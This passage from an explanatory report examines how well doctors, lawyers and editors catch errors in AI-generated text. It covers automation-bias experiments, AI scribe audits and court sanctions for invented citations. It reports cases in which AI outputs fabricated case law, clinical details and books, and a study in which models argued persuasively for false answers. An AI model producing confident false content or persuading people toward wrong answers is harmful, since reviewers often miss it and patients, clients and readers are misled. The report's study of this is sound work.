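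Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough, though they acknowledge that trust in AI or the convenience of a ready answer could also explain the result. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that wording matters. In that study, a conversation with a language model changed more people's answers than a bare statement of which answer was correct. Models arguing for a false answer were mostly about as persuasive as models arguing for a true one.

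In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle did not reliably change how often people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers (72% with the limit and 75% without). The limit mostly hurt those who rejected the advice. The share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6%, while more people replaced them with another wrong answer. A reviewer who can send a doubtful draft back may therefore cope better with a deadline than one who has to fix it. Thirty seconds on a short puzzle is also very different from a full day of approvals, when fatigue adds to the lack of time.

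Jones and colleagues found that people trusted AI from the start, before it had shown it was reliable. Their participants discussed a series of questions with a model that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Trust was high in the early conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they were persuaded 48% of the time by the model that had always been wrong, and no more often (38%) by the one that had always been right.

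This may explain why three wrong figures at the start did not make Beck and colleagues' participants more careful. They could learn from those errors only if they noticed them. Reviewers at work have the same problem. The errors they miss can't make them more suspicious, and if they miss most of them, the tool will seem nearly always right.

People may also try less hard when they think something else shares responsibility for the result. In the teacher experiment, teachers who saw the AI as responsible for its grade tended to change a harsh grade less, though this evidence has the same weakness as the ratings of ability. Cymek's students found fewer defects on circuit boards when a robot had already checked them, possibly for the same reason.

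If shared responsibility is part of the problem, holding people personally accountable should help. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research by Skitka and colleagues (2000) in which accountability for accuracy reduced errors of commission. But in their own experiments, a small personal stake had only a small effect. In one, participants won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI for help less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right with the same stakes. Larger stakes, such as a lawyer's risk of court sanctions, might do more.

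### Do artificial tasks exaggerate the problem?

Much of this evidence may not apply to ordinary workplaces. Shaw and Nave chose puzzles designed to fool people and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues used questions that their AI almost always got wrong. No sensible company would keep a tool that unreliable, and trained staff checking familiar work might do much better than volunteers solving puzzles.

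The objection holds for total harm. The researchers chose the error rate, so their results don't show how often real tools fail. The experiments measure the share of errors that people accept, which is a different factor in the formula for expected harm. If reviewers accepted 80% of wrong outputs, 160 of the 200 wrong messages in the company example would go out. With an error rate of 50%, the company would send 4,000 wrong messages, but reviewers would still catch 20% of the errors.

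That calculation assumes that people accept the same share of errors when errors are rare. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether their effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. Research on complacency suggests that people check a reliable machine less, and Jones and colleagues found that trust fell only after people saw mistakes, which a good tool seldom makes. People could therefore be more careful in experiments where the AI fails half the time than they would be at work, in which case the experiments understate the share of errors that people accept.

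The choice of puzzles is a more serious problem because the chatbot's wrong answers were unusually tempting. Beck and colleagues found that catch rates within a single task ranged from 31% to 82%, depending on the error. Cymek's students still found about two-thirds of the defects that the robot had missed. The 80% acceptance rate probably applies best to errors that match what the reviewer already believes and should not be used as a general estimate.

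The problem persists in more realistic tasks. The teachers were professionals doing a familiar job with the correct answers in front of them, and they still left part of the error uncorrected. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people in a simulated hiring task showed little bias when they chose without AI, but followed a severely biased AI's recommendations about 90% of the time. That task was still artificial, since the researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and used AI-written résumés.

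Studies also find that people sometimes trust advice too little. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people underused good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and so gained nothing from them on average. Radiologists may be less trusting than some other reviewers because they can look at the scan and form an opinion to compare with the prediction, whereas someone who reviews a generated summary without opening the original file has only the AI's version.

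## Whether clinicians catch errors in generated notes and messages

Medicine is a good place to test whether expertise lets reviewers recognise errors. Doctors train for years, must be licensed, and increasingly review generated text in their ordinary work, mostly consultation notes and replies to patients' messages. If expertise were enough, they should catch most serious mistakes.

### Wrong replies to patients

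Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained planted errors. One misspelt a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. In a third, the AI had missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

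The fourth message described a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The draft reply offered general advice about stomach viruses. Both conditions can cause vomiting and stomach pain, but most children recover from a stomach virus at home, while a child with ketoacidosis can die without urgent hospital treatment. A parent who trusted the reply might have delayed seeking care. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

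At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, including the misspelling and the outdated advice, which were visible on the page. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the drafts with errors. One corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one with its error uncorrected.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each wrong draft without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians must have edited each wrong draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful review would have been wrong about those physicians. California's AB 3030 might also have let the clinic send all these messages without an AI notice, because a physician had "read and reviewed" them.

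Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% (15 physicians) considered them safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a message containing an error. This fits the earlier finding that people keep trusting until they learn of a mistake.

The experiment had no comparison group of physicians writing without drafts, so some participants might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a misleading draft. It also tested only twenty volunteers answering invented patients, which is weak evidence for a general catch rate. In live use, clinicians ignore most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three American deployments in which staff used 12%, 18% and 20% of drafts, though the 18% figure rose to 36% in a follow-up that included nurses. Errors in unused drafts do no harm, so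 the experiment may overstate how many errors would reach patients.

### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources.

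Half of the physicians could see the suggestions as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Three doctors who did not know which group a physician belonged to marked the answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives these results:

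| | Sound suggestions | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound suggestions. If the cases were equally difficult and the errors did not reduce accuracy on the other cases, physicians with flawed suggestions chose the right diagnosis in only about 54% of the affected cases using the adjusted difference, or about 62% using the raw difference.

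The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from the help that the group given bad advice missed, rather than from damage done by the errors. The 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to the errors, but it may have reduced their effect. The trial had no untrained group to test this.

### What expertise adds

Medical students have much less knowledge to check an AI's claims against. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. None had begun their main hospital placements. A third worked alone, a third read a correct AI explanation with each question, and a third read a plausible but misleading one.

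*Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, gives scores of 21% for students working alone, 23% for those with correct explanations and 9% for those with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence from about 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students with correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those with misleading explanations were about equally confident either way, so they could no longer use their own doubts to spot errors.

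Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations did more harm than correct ones did good, but the size of that imbalance is puzzling. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers, or nearly two-thirds of all answers, were the option the explanation argued for. If students were that willing to follow an explanation, the correct ones should have raised scores far above 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to an answer. A score of 21% is close to what guessing would produce on questions with five options, so these students had little knowledge to check the explanations against.

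By the estimate above, the physicians in Pakistan got more than half of the affected cases right, compared with 9% for the misled students. Expertise probably explains much of that difference, but the tasks also differed. The physicians could ignore ChatGPT and look things up, while the students were given a misleading explanation on every question. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) adds that the students worked in an artificial test without supervision. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026), a trial with 186 students, suggests that warning students may not make up for their inexperience.

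Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues that gave the same task to nearly 800 people with different amounts of training, from members of the public to primary care physicians. They diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. For the public, explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI explained bad advice convincingly.

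However, physicians who saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion became more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with an explanation. Reviewers of generated text usually work in this order, as Biro's physicians presumably did.

Experience also gave only partial protection in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were simple categories, not generated text, but the radiologists made these errors even though they could see the image themselves.

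### Errors that clinicians do remove

Review looks more effective when the doctor already knows the case. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing AI drafts. An audit of the drafts found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

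The study's conditions made it easier for the physicians to catch the error. They had already written their own notes on the same patients, with only an hour's break between the two sessions, so they could compare the AI draft with their own understanding of the case. Six decisions about a single error are also very little evidence. Even if they were a random sample, the true removal rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

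The same study found no sign that editing made the notes more correct on average. Three other emergency physicians, who did not know how each note had been written, rated correctness at 4.45 out of 5 for the unedited drafts, 4.38 for the edited ones and 4.20 for the notes written by hand. Editing made the notes more concise but less complete, so the physicians may have deleted some true details along with the padding. But the drop in correctness was only 0.07 points, and the raters often disagreed. The difference between drafts and edited notes was no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first time each rater saw a draft.

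The audit also found six omissions. The physicians had omitted the same items from 21 of their 36 handwritten notes on those cases, which suggests most of the items were minor. Song and colleagues checked the omissions against the handwritten notes but not the edited ones, so the audit cannot show whether reviewers restore missing information.

In real clinics, clinicians change more than the wording of AI drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian health system. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved changes to tests or procedures, 27% to medication and 26% to diagnoses, with some passages counted in more than one category. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed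 it to 500 mg. Other clinicians corrected patients' names or changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. One replaced a firm diagnosis with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test.

These edits are good evidence that clinicians read at least some drafts closely, but they do not show what share of errors clinicians catch. Some edits fixed errors, while others added detail or reflected personal preference. Guo and colleagues selected notes that clinicians had edited, and did not check whether the drafts or final versions were correct or count the errors that remained.

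*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how many errors the drafts contained. During a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes or an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

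The physicians had been in the room with the patient, and the rating form asked separately about omissions and hallucinations. Under those conditions, doctors clearly can recognise serious errors in generated text, but it is less clear how carefully they reviewed the thousands of notes they did not rate. If the 5.3% rate applied to all of them, about 400 drafts in the pilot contained a serious error.

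Physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged, according to figures from the software company. They may have reviewed those notes and found nothing to fix, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problems. However, the ratings and the editing figures came from separate samples, so it is unknown whether any of the serious errors were in notes that went into the record unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

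Some mistakes are easy to notice. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that their AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. They also caught a draft that advised a patient who had mentioned having cancer to continue chemotherapy.

Missing information is harder for a reviewer to catch than a false statement. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and reported constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, and her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, so the physician had to think of pregnancy without being prompted by the text. Most of the physicians in Biro's study failed to supply what was missing in the case of the child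 with ketoacidosis.

Omissions may make up a growing share of errors as models improve. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found hallucinations in two and omissions in 25 of 100 clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer a leading model.

### How much clinicians say they check

In all these experiments, the physicians knew researchers were studying their work. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and other health workers at a large Romanian hospital about their normal practice. Of these, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, often for discharge summaries and referral letters that other clinicians would rely on.

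These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two-thirds (64.3%) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted AI more reported checking less, although the link was moderate. Users who had found a serious error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had not. Finding an error may have made people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors.

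The other 30% of outputs in the survey did not necessarily go into records unread, since some users may have skimmed routine text and concentrated on risky documents. But people tend to overstate how conscientious they are, and they can read a letter line by line without verifying it. As a rough illustration, if clinicians checked 70% of drafts and caught a third of the errors in those, the share Biro's physicians caught, they would catch about 23% of all errors.

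The sample is also small and comes from a single hospital, where fewer than half of those invited returned the questionnaire. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

### Whether anyone has measured harm to patients

None of these studies measured harm to patients. The experiments used invented messages, written cases, exam questions or old records. Taylor and colleagues studied current patients, but their severity scores are physicians' judgements of what might happen if an error stayed in the note. For *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) collected clinicians' accounts of scribe errors from Reddit, and they acknowledge that such accounts cannot confirm that a patient was harmed.

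In their editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call the safety of these tools an "urgent unanswered question". They want researchers to compare patient outcomes when doctors use AI scribes with outcomes when doctors take notes in other ways. They blame the lack of evidence partly on regulation, because many scribes fall outside medical device rules and their makers therefore have little commercial reason to publish safety data.

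AI notes reviewed by clinicians could be better than notes clinicians write themselves. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro note that exhausted doctors also make mistakes, which scribes might help to reduce, and in Seoul the edited drafts scored higher than notes written by hand. But Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, cite a study by Reddy and colleagues in which notes written by people were more thorough and more useful than those from 11 AI scribes across five standardised consultations. Neither the Seoul study nor Reddy's followed patients to see whether better notes led to better care.

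Sorin and Klang propose tracking errors after a doctor signs the note. Another clinician may copy a wrong dose into a new medication list, or omit a symptom from a referral because the first note left it out. The false diabetes diagnosis in London spread this way, from a summary to a screening invitation. Researchers could trace such errors through later records and count how many affected treatment. That would give estimates for the last two factors in the expected-harm formula (the share of uncaught errors that people act on and the loss per case). None of the studies of clinicians has measured either factor.

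## Whether the threat of sanctions makes lawyers verify citations

Unlike most people who review AI output, lawyers risk penalties for missing an error. Their work also suits review unusually well, because a lawyer can usually look up a cited case in minutes and the other side has a motive to expose a false one. If a duty backed by penalties makes reviewers check AI output anywhere, it should do so in court.

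### The duty to check

In US federal courts, Rule 11 makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents, whatever tool produced them. In 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, applied existing professional duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), the opinion requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI but lets the amount of verification depend on the tool and the task.

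Some judges also require a certificate. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began asking lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a similar rule for all its cases but declined to adopt it. Florida now requires anyone who signs a court filing to confirm that every cited authority exists and is cited accurately, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). Such certificates remind lawyers of their duty to check citations and make a breach easier to prove, but a lawyer who signs filings without checking them can also sign a certificate without checking.

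In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde* in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The ruling covered two cases. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court listed penalties ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

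### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 decisions

The best-known breach came in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers whose research subscription gave them little access to federal cases used ChatGPT instead and cited at least six cases it had invented. Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases* that they stood by the cases when the court and the other side questioned them, and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

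The story spread worldwide. The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, but he later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Many of these decisions contain only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

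The number of decisions per quarter has stopped growing. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* quotes Charlotin as saying in spring 2026 that it had levelled off at "around 350, 400 decisions a quarter". Robert's later figures are 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

Some of this decline may disappear as more cases are added to the database. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. The figures for the first two quarters are also higher than Charlotin estimated in the spring.

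Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts treat the two groups differently. In a run of 50 entries dated 22 April to 6 May 2026, Charlotin lists a sum of money against nine of 18 lawyers and none of 28 self-represented people. Most of the self-represented people received a warning or an order to explain themselves. Any test of whether penalties work should look at lawyers separately.

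US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. The quarterly totals do not separate lawyers from other people, so it is unclear from them whether lawyers' errors have started to fall.

It is also unclear whether the decline extends to Britain. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, lists 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases as of early September 2026, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 eight weeks later. Lawyers still make these mistakes despite *Ayinde*. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a barrister in a $21 million dispute who relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. A senior crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent case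 to the High Court, apparently after reading an AI answer to an internet search, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes The Guardian.

### A broken promise in Alabama

The Alabama Supreme Court's *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026) concerned Perry Hall, a lawyer who already knew that he had cited invented material. Hall represented two people who had lost a dispute over family trusts because they sued too late. His opening and reply briefs on appeal contained an "astounding" number of misquoted and fictitious cases, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations*.

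After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, Hall apologised in a footnote and promised that "the mistake will not recur". In the next sentence he cited two more cases that did not exist, according to Yellowhammer News' *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI*. The court ordered him to explain why it should not punish him. He asked to withdraw from the case, and at the hearing he admitted that he had used generative AI and that the citations were wrong.

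The court dismissed the appeal in April 2026. It ordered Hall to pay $17,200 of his opponent's legal fees and double the costs of the appeal, and barred him from filing anything there unless another lawyer also signs, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026). His clients might have lost the appeal anyway, because the trial court had already ruled that they sued too late.

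Hall had about as strong a reason to check as a lawyer can have, and he still did not look up the cases. One of the judges, Greg Cook, suspected that AI had written the apology too. Masnick (2026) reported in June that lawyers for a US campaign group had also reoffended, filing a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. But repeat offenders are a biased sample, because a lawyer who checks every citation after a warning never appears in a second ruling. We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how many lawyers change their behavior after a warning.

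### Three lawyers in Delaware

The Delaware case involved several lawyers who could each have caught the error. In 2026, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a 2025 brief that cited authorities AI had invented. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the court discovered the problem. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of the lawyers. He or she did not fine the third, who was local counsel, a Delaware lawyer who works on a case alongside lawyers from elsewhere. The local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

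Three lawyers reviewing the same brief may catch fewer invented citations than three independent checks would, because each may assume that a colleague has already checked. If each independently caught two-thirds of them, only about 4% would get past all three. A lawyer who receives a brief just before the deadline can also do little more than read it. Local counsel had a legal duty to check but apparently too little time. Sparing him the fine seems fair, but it also gives local counsel less reason to insist on seeing a draft earlier.

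### How strong the threat is

Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found monetary penalties in 158 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Professional sanctions, such as suspension, appeared in 116 entries.

Suppose checking a brief takes two hours, which the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour. If the draft has a 5% chance of containing an invented case, and a court would notice and fine the lawyer $3,000 half the time, the expected fine is $75, much less than the $600 of billable time. Suspension, lost clients and public ridicule make the expected penalty considerably larger, and a conscientious lawyer would check anyway. But a lawyer who believes the tool never invents cases will see no risk, however large the fine. Some of the tools in the database are sold specifically to lawyers, and these may seem especially safe.

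Courts also base penalties partly on what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Because lawyers can expect leniency if they apologise, they have a good reason to confess quickly, which helps courts correct the record, but less reason to check citations beforehand.

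### When the court makes the error

AI errors can also come from judges' chambers. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained them. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion with invented quotations in a securities case. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued an order that named people who were not parties and misquoted the state law at issue. The judges later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review in chambers. Because the drafts skipped that review, the two cases do not show how many errors it catches.

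Lawyers' errors can also end up in court orders. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports that a Georgia appeals court vacated a trial court's order in 2025 because the order relied on apparently AI-generated cases. In *Payne v. State* in May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated another order containing invented cases and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

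An error in a court record can spread to the databases that lawyers use to check citations. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling, and the two main US legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, added its full text to their databases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The services removed it within days, but until then a lawyer who looked up the case could have found it.

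### Is deterrence working?

Lawyers still file invented citations, but that doesn't show that sanctions have failed, just as continued speeding doesn't show that fines slow no one down. To know whether sanctions work, we would have to know how many invented citations lawyers would have filed without them. Pessimists point instead to the continuing cases. Robert Freund, a lawyer who tracks them, said in late 2025 that penalties "are not having a deterrent effect" because the problem "continues to happen" (quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*). *Who Checks the Citations?*, a 2026 paper by the Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, likewise argues that the problem will not correct itself and cites the growing number of cases.

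The number of recorded cases stopped growing while AI use kept spreading. Among students working at US law firms over the summer, 96% used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier, according to a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Lawyers may have learned to check citations, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, which would reduce the number of invented citations even if lawyers checked no more than before.

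The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts with an invented citation × (1 − catch rate) × share of the remaining errors that courts notice and write about

Here the catch rate is the share of bad drafts that the filers correct. With invented figures, very different situations produce the same plateau of 400 cases a quarter:

| Situation | AI-assisted filings | Drafts with an invented citation | Catch rate | Share courts notice | Recorded cases | Unnoticed cases |
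|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 5% | 80% | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Filers check more | 200,000 | 5% | 90% | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Models improve | 200,000 | 2.5% | 80% | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Models improve, filers and courts check less | 200,000 | 2% | 60% | 25% | 400 | 1,200 |

Deterrence works in the second row, has no effect in the third and may be weakening in the fourth. A fall in the number of cases would be just as ambiguous.

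To measure how often models produce bad drafts, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false in the earliest models, 1.2% in the best version from mid-2024 and 6.6% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gives lawyers more to check. These results are evidence against steady improvement up to 2025. But the tests ended before recorded cases began to fall, so Charlotin could still be right about 2026.

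### Attempts to find a denominator

A few studies estimate how many filings involve AI. In *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints from 2019 to 2026 through software that detects AI-written text. The software flagged 0.1% of complaints from 2019–2022, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. *The New Pro Se* used a different detection method and flagged 13.9% of self-represented people's complaints in certain types of case since generative AI became available, excluding those on standard forms.

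Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for relying on detection software and for neglecting other causes of the rise in self-represented cases, such as the economy. The software flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT, which suggests few false alarms, but it could miss AI text that people had edited. The sample had only 200 complaints a year, so the 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

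If AI use kept growing through 2026 while recorded cases fell, errors per AI-assisted filing probably fell too, at least among people representing themselves. But courts rarely fine those people, so better models seem more likely than fear of sanctions to explain the drop. Neither study measures AI use by lawyers, and a filing written with AI may contain no invented citations.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 US cases with documented AI hallucinations to roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. Documented errors are therefore rare in the court system as a whole, but this rate doesn't measure how carefully AI users check citations, because most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI.

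Nobody knows how many errors go unnoticed, but opposing lawyers miss some. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, an appeals court preparing for a hearing in 2026 found at least three apparently fictitious cases in a brief, along with ten citations that misrepresented the law. Neither opposing lawyer had raised the problem, and one said she had focused on the part about her own client, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Errors that judges notice may also go unrecorded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw.

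A better test would take a random sample of lawyers' briefs from before and after a court introduced a penalty or certification rule, look up every citation, and compare the results with those from similar courts without the rule. None of these studies did that. The test would also have to check more than whether each case exists, because Liu and colleagues describe real cases cited with invented quotations, wrong page numbers or misstated rulings, which take longer to find. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his quotations were false and filed a correction that only removed the quotation marks, leaving the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court fined the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, $2,500.

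## Whether editors and peer reviewers catch errors in generated articles and images

Published work often has more reviewers than a legal brief. An editor and then a copy editor may check a newspaper article, and several experts review a scientific paper. More reviewers should catch more errors, unless each relies on the others to find them, as the three lawyers in Delaware may have done.

### A reading list that nobody looked up

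In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of the titles and descriptions were false, according to one newspaper's apology, quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*. One of them was *Tidewater*, a nonexistent climate novel attributed to Isabel Allende. The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia had used AI for research and, as Fortune (2025) reported, did not double-check the results.

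Buscaglia produced the supplement for King Features, which sells comics and articles to newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) reports that he did not disclose his use of AI and that the Inquirer's newsroom did not help edit the section. The Sun-Times' circulation department had bought it to save money. Nobody at the Sun-Times' owner reviewed it because, as an executive said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process".

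Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, does not really blame the newspapers' editors, since the section came from a respected supplier that should have edited it thoroughly. King Features had a strict policy against AI-written content, but such a policy only works if somebody checks for breaches. Searching for 15 titles takes perhaps 15 minutes, and apparently nobody had that job. Axios describes a March 2026 paper that found similar behaviour among service workers, who failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors.

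A book blogger exposed the list four days after the Inquirer printed it, according to the timeline in Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The known harm was mostly to the newspapers' reputations. The Sun-Times now has editors review the content it licenses.

### Deloitte's refund

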